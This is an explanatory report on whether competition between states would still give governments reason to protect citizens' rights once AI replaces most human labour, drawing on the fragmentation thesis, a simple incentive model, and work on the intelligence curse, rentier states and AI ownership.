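# Whether AI-era great-power competition would still reward protecting citizens' rights

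## How rivalry between states was supposed to protect subjects

The fragmentation thesis holds that Europe's division into competing states pushed rulers to concede liberties to their subjects. A king who robbed his merchants or drove out his dissenters lost taxes, skills and soldiers, some of them to neighboring kings. Bad treatment therefore weakened a ruler even where no court or parliament could forbid it. The argument dates from the eighteenth century and assumes that states draw their strength from people, which was so ordinary then that its proponents seldom examined it. Artificial intelligence puts that assumption in doubt. If machines come to do most of the work, the research and much of the fighting, a government may compete as hard as ever with its rivals and still gain little by protecting its citizens.

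### Three routes from rivalry to liberty

Edward Gibbon made an early and famous version of this argument in the first volume of his *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), in a passage that IR Folks from Times Past reprints in *Edward Gibbon on the Snowden Affair* (2013). He thought a tyrant in divided Europe would feel some restraint from the example of his equals and the fear of his enemies, and that his victim could always escape across a border. Roman subjects had no such escape once one man held the empire, and "the world became a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". The economic historian Mark Koyama's *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021) traces the argument from Montesquieu and David Hume to the historian Walter Scheidel, who told Stanford News (2019) that competition among Europe's states, despite the suffering it caused, fostered the innovation behind modern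 prosperity and politics.

Rivalry could work on a ruler through defeat, through departure or through imitation, and AI need not affect all of these equally.

Defeat in war is the harshest penalty that rivalry imposes on states. *The second image reversed*, by the political scientist Peter Gourevitch (1978), compares war to a market because it rewards some ways of organising a state and punishes others. *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, by the sociologist Charles Tilly, describes how this could lead to rights. After about 1750, European armies and navies grew so large that rulers relied less on mercenaries and more on their own populations, both for recruits and for new taxes to pay them. People resisted, sometimes by open revolt. Officials responded with a mixture of repression and bargaining, and the struggle produced citizenship, a tie in which each side has obligations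 that the other can enforce. The exchange was plainest in France in 1792, when the revolutionary government, at war abroad, gave the vote to wage-earners without property, largely on the ground that men who might have to die for a government should help to choose it.

But war rewards whatever produces military force, so subjects gain only when that force depends on their cooperation. Gourevitch's contrast between Prussia and England is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the thesis that rivalry protects subjects. In the seventeenth century Prussia, which was flat and exposed, responded to military pressure by becoming a garrison state. Its ruler persuaded the Estates, the assembly of the privileged orders, to accept a standing army that he controlled and financed without them. England was protected by the Channel, so it needed no such army and developed constitutional government.

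Rivalry between states could also protect subjects without war, because they could leave or move their wealth abroad. *Exit, Voice, and the State*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1978), collects eighteenth-century arguments for this. Montesquieu put his hopes in the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without a trace. Princes who could no longer seize that wealth would have to govern better. Adam Smith observed that an owner of capital, unlike a landowner, can move it away from a prying tax collector, along with the jobs it supports. Turgot extended the idea to people, predicting in 1778 that the chance of asylum in America would oblige European governments to be just. The place of refuge need not itself be free, only independent. IR Folks from Times Past makes this point about Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed American surveillance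 in 2013 and found shelter under a government with a poor human-rights record.

Imitation needs only a ruler who can see what his rivals do well. Prussia is again an example, but this time in the opposite direction. Napoleon crushed its army at Jena–Auerstedt in 1806, and the king, who had lost half his territory according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Reform, Prussian-style*, agreed to sweeping reform. The following year, in *On the Reorganization of the Prussian State*, the statesman Karl August von Hardenberg advised him that the principles of the French Revolution had become so strong that a state which refused them could expect either ruin or their imposition by force. His plan combined freeing the peasantry with strengthening the army. He wanted to abolish hereditary bondage at once, open state posts to talent from every class, require military service without exemptions, and end caning in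 the ranks.

The Prussian king's edict of October 1807, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Prussian "October Edict" of 1807*, ended serfdom throughout the realm from November 1810. The king appealed to justice, but much of his reasoning was economic. He argued that the old restrictions lowered the value of labour and held back a force that could restore the country's farming.

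Historians dispute how general such effects were. Koyama concedes that nobody can yet quantify how much fragmentation mattered. Grzymala-Busse (2022) thinks war-centred accounts neglect the medieval church, and *Why Europe* also points to the balance within each state between monarchs and their nobles, clergy and townsmen. For AI, the relevant issues are how the mechanism worked and whether the conditions it depended on could disappear.

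### What the argument takes for granted

There are four such conditions:

1. The state needed its people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers.
2. People could leave, or could stay and withhold their effort.
3. A rival would profit from what the ruler lost.
4. The ruler cared about his power relative to other rulers.

Tilly proposed that broad citizenship depended on extensive taxation at home, large armies recruited at home, and political coalitions that crossed class lines. He argued that binding consultation of citizens also depended on domestic taxes, as opposed to revenue that a state draws directly from exports. He was writing in 1995 about European history, not AI, but his argument already contains an exception, since a ruler who can raise revenue without the population's help has less reason to ask the population for anything.

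Exit is the ability of a person, a firm or an asset to leave a country or to withhold its contribution. Hirschman used the word only for leaving, and called complaint from within "voice". Withholding can hurt a ruler as much as leaving. Tilly reports that between 1798 and 1805 almost every French district south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon listed at least 30 per cent of its conscripts as having deserted or never turned up.

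Exit gives a ruler a reason to act, but not necessarily in ways that benefit subjects. Hirschman compares two small states that were losing people fast in the 1950s. Ireland, where emigration had reached about 15 per thousand inhabitants a year, adopted a national plan in 1958 to develop the economy and keep people at home, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall. At other times governments have had reason to welcome departures. Many socialists and anarchists left Europe for America in the nineteenth century, which made politics at home calmer. The ability to leave is also very unequal. The rich can move more easily than the poor, and Hirschman thought that in his day capital flight often blocked taxes on privilege and reforms meant to share growth more fairly. The threat of exit therefore favours people who are able to leave and whose departure would harm the state, and they may be a small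 part of the population.

Gibbon's argument depends on rival states having a reason to admit exiles. His exile finds a new fortune abroad to match his merit, which assumes that his hosts value that merit. If they do not, they may have no more use for him than the tyrant had, and may close their border to him.

Immanuel Kant argued in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that a state which restricts civic freedom damages its commerce and therefore its power abroad, so ambition alone should lead rulers to ease these restrictions gradually. He added a condition, "always assuming that the latter [the rulers] know their own interest". A ruler may misjudge that interest. He may also correctly judge that his own subjects or generals threaten him more than any foreign army does, and prefer a weaker country that he can control. Rivalry between states therefore restrained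 a ruler only where protecting people added more to his strength than it took away.

### Rights, welfare and privileges

Whether the restraint survives AI depends partly on whether one hopes it would protect rights or welfare. Rights are legal protections of person, speech, property and political voice that a ruler cannot withdraw at will. Welfare is how well people live, including their income, housing and health care, and a ruler can provide it without conceding any rights. In Qatar, for example, citizens pay no income tax on their wages and receive free schooling and health care. But they cannot form political parties or vote the emir out, so they do not control the decisions their comfort depends on.

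Rights can also improve while welfare declines. The October Edict gave Prussian villagers their legal freedom, but many who held their plots only on temporary terms then lost them to the lord's estate. The distinction matters because a common reassurance about an automated economy, that it would be rich enough to keep everyone in comfort, is a claim about welfare. Even if it is true, people might still lose their rights.

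General rights cover everyone, while special privileges are terms that a ruler grants to a favoured firm, zone or profession, usually because he wants something from it. When China opened its special economic zone at Shenzhen in 1980, foreign investors there got lower taxes and more freedom in business than firms elsewhere in the country, but the political rights of the Chinese population did not change. The distinction is often less clear in practice. Even the October Edict, with its promise to every inhabitant, left separate landownership laws in force for people whose religion kept them from the full duties of citizenship.

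Rivalry can produce privileges instead of rights. Tilly notes that under Louis XIII and Louis XIV the French crown sold or leased charters and privileges for cash advances to pay for its wars. The pressure of war was intense, but only a limited group gained favours from it. National citizenship came with the Revolution, when the state began to deal directly with ordinary people for their service and taxes. If this reading is right, how many people competition protects depends on how many the state needs, and a contest for scarce talent or capital could continue indefinitely without helping anyone else.

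### What AI could change

Labour-replacing AI means AI that does most paid work better or more cheaply than people, with robots where needed. It runs on compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and operate it. The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work, and in most rich countries it is between half and two thirds. It is only a rough guide to how far a state's power rests on its people, because soldiers earn a tiny part of national income but may decide whether the state survives.

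Automation can be divided into three stages. In the first, people still do the work and use AI as a tool to get more of it done, so the old conditions hold. They may even grow stronger, since the state loses twice as much when an engineer who produces twice as much emigrates.

In the second stage, AI does much of the work by itself, which affects people's bargaining power unevenly. A state might stop needing most of its clerks and programmers while it still badly needs electricians, chip engineers and infantry. The people it still needs can ask for protection, but they may obtain it only for themselves rather than for everybody. Timing also matters, because a government could come to rely on machines for revenue years before it can rely on them to fight, or the reverse.

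In the third stage, AI does nearly all the work, including research and most of what armies do. Taxes then come mainly from the owners of compute, or the state owns the compute itself. A ruler loses almost nothing when a citizen emigrates or goes on strike, and a rival gains almost nothing by taking her in. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse. A ruler might still have reasons to protect rights, but they would not come from the need for ordinary labour. They could include the need for popular consent or for the few specialists whom machines cannot replace, the inventiveness of free societies, and the trust of foreign allies.

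In December 2026 the world is still in the first stage, with software already moving into the second.

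## A simple model of whom a competing ruler protects

As machines take over more of the work, a ruler loses less by mistreating most people, but he may still need to treat some of them well. Political scientists had a theory of who those people would be long before the question came up about AI, and that theory starts from taxes.

### Concessions go to wealth that can escape

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*, model how parliaments arose in Western Europe. In their model, a government wants revenue from citizens who can move their assets out of its reach. It may do best to bargain, giving taxpayers some of the policies they prefer so that they pay more willingly. The main result is that these bargains can become better for citizens as their assets become more mobile.

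A one-line formula, which is not Bates and Lien's own, captures the reasoning. Suppose a ruler taxes a group's wealth B at a rate t, and a fraction e of that wealth would escape if he refused the group some concession. Granting the concession then saves him this much revenue:

t × B × e

A ruler grants a group protection if it saves him more than it costs him. Suppose a king taxes merchants and landowners at 20 per cent. Each group holds wealth of 100 and wants a promise that he will not seize property at will. If he refuses, the merchants will ship 30 abroad, while the landowners can hide only 5. A promise therefore saves him 6 in tax revenue from the merchants and 1 from the landowners. If either promise would cost him 3 in seizures he could no longer make, he will protect the merchants and keep seizing the landowners' property.

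B matters as much as e, so mobility alone is not enough to protect workers. Suppose half of a country's workers would emigrate over some abuse. If their taxable income is 100, the government stands to lose 10 in revenue. If AI has cut that income to 10, the government stands to lose only 1, even though the workers are just as free to leave.

Bates and Lien also concluded that particular groups of private owners can gain control over public policy in this way. They thought their analysis explained the limitations of democracy as well as its origins.

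The history behind this model is open to dispute. In poor farming kingdoms, the richest people and those best able to stand up to a king were usually the nobles, not the owners of movable money. Where nobles paid no tax, they had little reason to support an assembly that set taxes, so the assemblies declined. *Taxation of the Rich and the Origins of Constitutionalism*, a conference paper, proposes that representative institutions took hold only where powerful groups had to contribute and so had a reason to negotiate regularly with the ruler. If that is right, a government that attracted AI firms with tax exemptions might also remove their reason to care about parliament.

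People who cannot move may still benefit from the mobility of others. *Welfare effects of tax competition* models politicians who divert public money to themselves. Where impatience makes them take a lot, greater capital mobility forces them to take less because they must compete for that capital. This improves the welfare of citizens in general but does not give them more rights.

### How technology changes which societies survive

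A ruler can refuse all of these bargains and stay in power for a long time if his neighbours are no better organised than he is, but he is in trouble if one of them finds a stronger arrangement. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, explained the success of the sovereign territorial state partly in this way. Such states organised their economies more rationally, for example with standard weights and measures, and this went together with a greater capacity to wage war.

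In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024) argue that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, limits how a state can organise itself. Each state must be able to compete with the others, and what that requires changes as technology changes.

Two of their diagrams show how this can go well or badly. Both compare possible societies by how well people live in them and how competitive they are. Technology determines which societies are possible, and rivalry eliminates those that are not competitive enough. In the first diagram, a new technology makes possible some societies that are both good to live in and highly competitive. States adopt these arrangements, and welfare rises.

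The other diagram starts from the same position, and the new technology again makes some better societies possible. But the most competitive societies it allows are worse to live in than the existing ones. Once some states reorganise this way, the rest have to match them or risk defeat. Even if every state picks the best society that is still competitive, people end up worse off than before the technology. For example, AI might let machines do the work while everyone shares the proceeds, but a country that chose this could fall behind a rival that spent the proceeds on more machines.

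Changes in military technology centralised power in the Bronze Age and spread it more widely in the Iron Age. Bronze made very good weapons but was scarce, so a state could equip only a small elite of warriors in chariots, who dominated the battlefield. Later improvements in metalworking made iron weapons available to a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, and economic inequality fell. Horses appear to have had a similar effect to bronze. According to *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), monarchies tended to arise where the main military technology favoured looters, such as people who fought on horseback. The pattern is loose, as some early states were republican or mixed.

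These cases matter because the last two centuries suggest a more hopeful pattern, in which technical progress and military competition go along with freer and richer populations. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) doubts that this trend will necessarily continue. Industrial machinery made human labour more productive, and educated, free workers later became especially valuable in knowledge economies, so national power came to depend on them. AI could reverse the trend if it replaces more labour than it assists and if governments no longer need their citizens' support. Dafoe also points out that the much earlier shift to farming did not obviously improve people's lives. He uses the term "value erosion" for the general danger that states in a high-stakes contest will give up anything they value if it reduces their performance.

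### When protection makes a state stronger

Rights reduce a state's performance if they take away more power than they add. The small model below makes this comparison precise. It is an illustration created for this report, and its numbers are invented.

Assume that a state's power comes partly from its people's labour and partly from everything else, including land, machines and compute. The labour weight s measures how much the labour matters. If effective labour rises by 1 per cent, power rises by about s per cent. Protecting rights then does three things:

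- It multiplies effective labour by (1 + g), because people who do not fear arrest or seizure work harder, learn more and are less likely to leave.
- It costs a fraction c of the state's power, for instance because courts delay a mobilisation or stop the government from taking land it wants.
- It adds a gain h that does not depend on mass labour. This could come from better inventions or from the trust of foreign allies.

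Protection makes the state stronger when

(1 − c)(1 + h)(1 + g)^s > 1

The labour weight, s, is an exponent because it determines how much a gain in labour increases the state's power. A 50 per cent gain in labour would increase power by 50 per cent if s were 1, and not at all if s were 0.

Suppose g is 0.5, c is 0.1 and h is initially zero. A labour weight of 0.6 is close to the labour share in many rich countries today. At that weight, 1.5^0.6 is about 1.28, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 1.15, so protecting rights makes the state about 15 per cent stronger. At a weight of 0.1 the result is 0.94, so protection makes the state about 6 per cent weaker. Protection makes no difference to the state's strength when s is about 0.26. At s = 0, protection strengthens the state only if h exceeds about 11 per cent, since 0.9 × 1.11 is roughly 1.

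| Labour weight s | Change in state power if h = 0 | Change in state power if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +15% | +38% |
| 0.3 | +2% | +22% |
| 0.1 | −6% | +12% |
| 0 | −10% | +8% |

In the middle column, the benefit shrinks for a long time before it becomes a loss. A government could automate half of its economy and still gain from protecting rights. With h at 0.2, protection is a net benefit at every labour weight, so the argument that rivalry will still give governments a reason to protect people after full automation depends on whether h is really that large.

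The threshold is very sensitive to the other assumptions. In general it is

s* = −ln[(1 − c)(1 + h)] / ln(1 + g)

If protection raised effective labour by only 20 per cent rather than 50, and h were still zero, the threshold would be about 0.58, just below today's labour share. If protection reduced state power by 5 per cent rather than 10, with g back at 0.5, the threshold would drop to about 0.13. The model therefore cannot predict when protecting rights would stop benefiting a ruler. But whenever g is positive, a falling s weakens the ruler's incentive to protect them, and there are good reasons to expect s to fall. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, suggests that AI's ability to automate labour could become the source of economic competitiveness.

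A loss of 6 per cent may sound too small to matter between great powers. Whether it does depends on how reliably the stronger side wins. A simulation of early states in *Why we live in hierarchies* has a formula for this, in which an attacker with power F defeats a defender with power G with probability

F^a / (F^a + G^a)

The exponent a sets how much a difference in strength affects who wins. If two states are equal except that one protects rights at a labour weight of 0.1, the protecting state wins 48 per cent of the contests it starts when a is 1, but only 34 per cent when a is 10. In the simulation, the leading community of each state decides every year whether to attack its weakest neighbour, so even a modest disadvantage could be fatal over many years.

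### Whether the ruler goes along

Even when protecting rights would strengthen his country, a ruler may prefer a weaker one that he can control. Let b stand for what he gains personally from unchecked control, such as the freedom to enrich his friends and silence people who might replace him. Let w stand for how much his survival depends on his country's power relative to others. He protects rights if

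w × ln[(1 − c)(1 + h)(1 + g)^s] > b

The logarithm is positive when protection strengthens the state and negative when it weakens it, so w magnifies whichever effect is already there.

At a labour weight of 0.6, with the same numbers as before and h at zero, the logarithm is about 0.14. Suppose b is 0.1. If w is 0.5, the left side is 0.07 and the ruler prefers to keep his unchecked control. If rivalry intensifies and w rises to 1, the left side is 0.14 and he gives it up. This is the fragmentation thesis in simple form, and it may explain why Prussia's rulers responded so differently to military pressure in the seventeenth century and in 1807. In the earlier period, sharing power with the Estates had seemed harmful to the army, whereas by 1807 the state needed willing peasants and soldiers.

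At a labour weight of 0.1 the logarithm is about −0.06. A ruler with a positive b then refuses to protect rights whether rivalry is weak or sharp, so his subjects lose little more when it sharpens. People whose government still protects rights have the most to lose. Their leader may believe in those rights, or may expect voters and judges to punish him for violating them, and either makes b negative. Suppose b is −0.1. When w is 1, the left side is −0.06, which is greater than b, so he protects rights at some cost to national power. When w rises to 2, the left side falls to −0.13 and he stops protecting them. Sharper rivalry therefore helps citizens only when the product is greater than 1, and when the product is less than 1 it mainly harms those whose governments had been protecting their rights.

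Abandoning protection may not give a ruler an advantage over rivals. If two equal rivals both abandon it at a labour weight of 0.1, each becomes about 7 per cent stronger and neither gains on the other, while the citizens of both lose their rights. Dafoe thinks that global institutions could in principle prevent such losses, but that great-power rivalry makes these institutions especially hard to build.

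Some historical work casts doubt on how much w depends on foreign rivals. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the standard account in which foreign competition drives rulers to extract more from their populations. It argues that leaders gather as many resources as they can because they compete for power at home, whatever the outside pressure. Even without foreign rivals, such a ruler would want productive subjects and would lose interest in them as s fell. The study also finds that international competition speeds up centralisation only where states already have reasons to prefer direct rule. Similarly, rivalry in the model acts through w to strengthen an existing incentive but cannot create one.

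### Where the model is too simple

The model treats the labour weight as fixed, although rulers can change it. A ruler who dislikes depending on his workers has a reason to automate their jobs even if the machines are somewhat worse, because each step makes the workers easier to ignore later. Rivalry may also encourage automation. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states and countries competed harder. If AI follows that pattern, rivalry will both raise w and lower s. This could make a ruler more careful with his people in the early years and less careful later.

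The formula also assumes that labour and machines make each other more useful, whereas labour-replacing AI is more like a substitute for workers. This matters less than one might expect. Suppose power depends on the total amount of work done, and AI does nineteen units for every one that people do. Raising people's output by half then adds 2.5 per cent to the total. After the 10 per cent lost to protection, the state is about 8 per cent weaker, which is also what the original formula gives for a labour weight of 0.05.

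A more serious problem is that the model has only one kind of citizen. Suppose the total labour weight is 0.1, but a small group of specialists accounts for 0.08 of it. General rights still weaken the state by about 6 per cent. Protecting only the specialists restricts the ruler in far fewer cases. If those restrictions reduce his power by just 2 per cent, the state becomes about 1 per cent stronger overall. He would then grant the specialists a privilege and leave everyone else without rights, which is Bates and Lien's result with skill in place of movable wealth.

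The model also has no parliament, court or election. It has one ruler who does whatever he prefers, and a single number, b, represents everything that might stop him. Real leaders share power with people who have their own interests. Officials might refuse an order to withdraw rights, or voters might remove the government before it could act. But voters can fear foreign rivals too, and if they came to see rights as a weakness in the contest, an election could speed up the loss of those rights.

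## The argument that rival states would invest in AI rather than people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that when a government gains little from its people's work, competition with other states would push it to shift spending from schools to chips, data centres and power stations. They compare such a government to those of countries that depend on oil revenue. The comparison is more convincing about the loss of rights than about the loss of welfare, and its strength depends largely on who owns the AI.

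### From income tax to AI revenue

Drago and Laine do not set out their argument as a list, but it comes down to seven premises:

1. States look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, and they can affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening revolt.
2. Most governments live on taxes from a varied economy, so they collect more when their citizens produce more. This gives them a reason to pay for schools and roads, and also to keep fair courts and let people speak freely.
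3. Once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies stop hiring people. Wages shrink, and income tax shrinks with them.
4. Governments turn to taxing AI companies and the businesses that use AI.
5. Educating a child then brings in no later tax, while building a data centre does.
6. Money to support people has to come largely from AI companies. A state that takes it from them may fall behind other states.
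7. People without wages have little to bargain with, so they cannot make the government change course.

Drago and Laine think incentives explain only part of how states behave. They also credit the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, and the wealth and technology that made it affordable to help the poor. AI would add to the wealth and affect the ideas in some complicated way, but it would remove the government's own interest in having free and educated citizens.

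The argument also applies to jobs that people will always want a human to do, which are commonly cited as a reassurance. Parents may well go on preferring human teachers, but somebody has to pay those teachers. In this scenario, the state gets nothing back for doing so and most parents have no wages.

Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their money for a sign that the curse has begun. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They write that the curse is taking hold if revenue elsewhere starts to look like that of these resource-producing states.

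This is a less reliable sign than it seems, because Norway and Congo depend on resources to about the same degree:

| Country | State revenue from oil or mining | How people live | Political rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 30% | Second-highest score in the world on the UN's Human Development Index | Stable democracy since 1905 |
| DR Congo | About a third | Almost three quarters lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 | Long history of authoritarian rule |
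| Saudi Arabia | 75% | Free schooling and health care for citizens | Monarchy without national elections |

### What a rival adds

Most of these premises would apply even to a country with no rivals. Rivals become relevant to the argument when the government considers taxing AI companies to support its people. Drago and Laine cover this step in only one sentence, using the example of a basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

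A state that spends on its people would lose more power relative to its rivals the faster an automated economy grows. Suppose two states start with equal economies. One reinvests everything it can spare and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the other gives a fifth of that investment to its people and grows by 24 per cent. After ten years the first state's economy is about 60 per cent larger. At growth rates closer to today's, say 3 per cent against 2.4 per cent, the gap after ten years is only about 6 per cent.

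On the other hand, fast growth would shrink the share of output needed to support people. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy. If output rose tenfold, the same consumption would be about 7 per cent of it, unless AI companies had bid up the price of land and energy. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften the competition, but they see no level of wealth at which states would stop competing. They point out that geopolitical tension has risen sharply even though the world is richer than ever.

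So far this is an argument about welfare. A basic income uses money that could have bought chips, whereas a vote or a fair trial costs very little. But people can use their rights to divert money from AI or block its construction, for example by electing a party that promises a larger basic income or by going to court to stop a data centre from being built. A government that feared its rivals might then treat the vote itself as a threat to investment.

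The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes a similar argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He argues that once a country's production and military power no longer depend on its population, its elites would have a reason to unwind public education and no reason to support a basic income. He also thinks geopolitical competition would lead governments to give AI companies their own legal regime, a special privilege of the kind Louis XIV sold. Carvalho presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

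Rivalry between states was intense in nineteenth-century Latin America, but the people gained little from it. The sociologist Miguel Centeno, whom Drago and Laine cite in a footnote, asked why war there did not build states as it had in Europe. Wars caused deficits in both places, but Latin American governments mostly covered theirs with foreign loans or by selling access to a commodity, and did not raise taxes much at home. Peru, for example, had guano, the seabird droppings that farmers abroad bought as fertiliser. A government with guano to sell could skip much of the bargaining with ordinary people that Tilly describes in Europe.

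### Soldiers, police and courts

Taxes are only part of what a state needs from its people. The title of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as each stops needing human participation. This can happen without anyone seizing power. People influence institutions openly, for example by voting, but also because institutions cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is hard to notice because no society has ever been without it.

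They agree with Drago and Laine on tax but go further on the security forces. A government cannot treat its soldiers and police, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance weaken both restraints, and may also let the government stop a protest before it starts.

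The law similarly depends on people. They write and interpret it, and the officials who apply it use their own judgement. If AI systems drafted the statutes and decided the cases, the law might become too complicated for citizens to use without an AI of their own. Citizens would then find their rights harder to invoke, even though those rights remained on paper.

States would automate these functions partly because of their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep relying on people for defence, economic development or regulation to be at a disadvantage against countries that hand more of this work to AI. Even a government that didn't want to escape its citizens' control might do it. The citizens might be pleased at first, because crime and petty corruption could fall and public services could improve, but they would slowly lose their say in how the country was run. By then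 the state would also have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties.

Even if withdrawing rights came to do a government less harm, it would still need a reason to withdraw them. It would have to want something that those rights prevent, and competition with rival states could give it such a goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* bases its argument on incentives but does not measure their strength.

### Whether AI income resembles oil income

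Both works use the idea of the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource, in the classic case one sold abroad, rather than from taxing its people's work. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe two decades of scholarship that links oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth.

But rentier states do not all neglect their people, and Oman is evidence of this. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the tokens (small units of text) it processes, wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 each country earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s.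 In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

Neither population could vote its ruler out. Oil money left both rulers free to decide how well their people would live, and one was generous, which Eibl and Hertog attribute to his fear of revolt. If AI income works like oil income, citizens should be more likely to lose control of their government than their standard of living.

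The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib deny that income from AI works like oil income. Their August 2026 paper, *Liberalism Forever*, returns to the economist Hazem Beblawi's 1987 work on rentier states, which *Gradual Disempowerment* draws on. Beblawi required a rentier state's rent to come mainly from abroad, writing that an internal rent, "even substantial, is not sufficient", and required that only a small share of the population take part in producing the rent. The Gulf states meet both conditions. They own the oil and need few of their citizens to extract and sell it.

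A government that taxed privately owned AI, by contrast, would depend on the owners for revenue, according to Goldstein and Salib. If the owners refused to pay or threatened to halt production, it would lose revenue, as it does today when workers strike. The tax would fall on capital, whereas today it falls mainly on labour, but Goldstein and Salib think this makes little difference.

The condition about foreign income protects the great powers less than it protects other countries. If American companies sold AI to the whole world, the American government would be taxing money that came largely from foreign customers, as an oil exporter does. The government of a country that buys AI would instead have to find a way to tax the foreign owners or go without that revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models such a country, where foreign owners of AI collect about an eighth of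 national output, or about a quarter if they also own the software and designs behind the robots. These shares are assumptions, not estimates. The leading AI labs still lose money, and competition could keep their profits low.

A state that relied on AI for its income would have even less reason than an oil state to invest in its people. Drago and Laine note that oil runs out, so even a comfortable oil state has some reason to develop its people's skills. They connect Saudi Arabia's attempts to reform its treatment of women with its plan to build an economy beyond oil. A state that relied on AI would lack this reason. Oil states also need people as soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them too.

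### What oil did to countries that were already democracies

Norway is the standard example of a country that found oil and kept its freedom. When Drago and Laine wrote, its national fund held over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden on how hard this would be to copy. Before it found oil, Norway already had a long-established democracy, a civil service with little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinized these institutions.

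Goldstein and Salib give a different reason for Norway's success. The state has a large stake in the oil, but it needs voters' consent to govern and private companies' help to get the oil out, so it has to stay responsive to people outside the government.

Norway's example alone cannot settle the matter. A reader commenting on *the intelligence curse an essay series*, a posting of the essays on the forum LessWrong, objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions alone made the difference. However, a broader study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found a similar pattern. According to Drago and Laine's summary, most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm.

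Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo went further and disputed the whole pattern in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies had mostly compared oil countries with other countries over a few decades, so any lasting difference between the two groups, such as a history of weak government, could look like an effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and checked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such effect, and some of their tests suggested that resources had helped democracy.

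Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the damage began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and kept much more of the profit. If they are right, a valuable resource does little political harm until the state collects the income. That would make it more dangerous for a government to own the AI than to tax companies that own it.

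This evidence is fairly encouraging for countries that are already democracies when AI takes over most work, but offers little reassurance to others. It also explains why *Position* urges governments to tax AI early, before they lose the incentive. But Norway still needs its people, because it gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil and Norwegians do nearly all the country's work. No democracy has yet had to survive without either of these.

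### Who would own the AI

Goldstein and Salib's reply is strongest if many citizens own AI. They describe four possible worlds, and the state depends on different people in each.

A government that owned a single dominant AI would be much like a Gulf state with oil, and would not need anybody to pay tax. If a handful of companies competed with similar systems instead, the government would need their cooperation. The companies could bargain for protection of their own property, but they would have no particular reason to bargain for anyone else's rights.

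In a third scenario, many cheap models can do most valuable work, so ownership of the models is broad. However, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the scarce input in a fully automated economy to be physical capital such as compute and robots, and expect its share of income to rise towards 100%. A household with a free copy of an excellent model but no chips to run it on would earn little from it.

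In the last of the four worlds, billions of AI agents own themselves and sell their labour, so the state would depend on them. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for the human population, inequality at home is the same whether AI's earnings go to foreigners or to independent AIs.

Current ownership is closer to the world with a handful of companies. Growiec and colleagues compare Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States the figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, and ownership of start-ups is even more concentrated. Labour is spread far more evenly because everyone has one brain. When national income shifts from wages to AI, more of it goes to the few people who own AI.

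Goldstein and Salib answer that if the state taxes and redistributes enough, ordinary people can buy AI assets, and the state will come to depend on these new owners. Growiec and colleagues also favour spreading ownership, through a "universal basic capital" that would give everyone a stake. This might even ease the conflict with rivals, since companies can keep reinvesting their profits while citizens hold the shares. But those citizens would have much less power than workers who can strike, because a small shareholder cannot switch off a data centre, and the company pays its tax before she receives any dividend.

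A democracy might not need broad ownership of AI. Goldstein and Salib think that if one private company owned all the AI, voters could easily expropriate it, or tax it heavily and share out the proceeds, and that the arrangement would last because the losers would be a small minority. They concede that it would reduce economic growth. A country without rivals might accept slower growth, but one with a fast-growing rival would lose relative power. This is the loss Drago and Laine had in mind, and Goldstein and Salib do not discuss it here. Owners who can move their chips or profits abroad would also be harder to tax, and in Bates and Lien's model it is such owners who win concessions.

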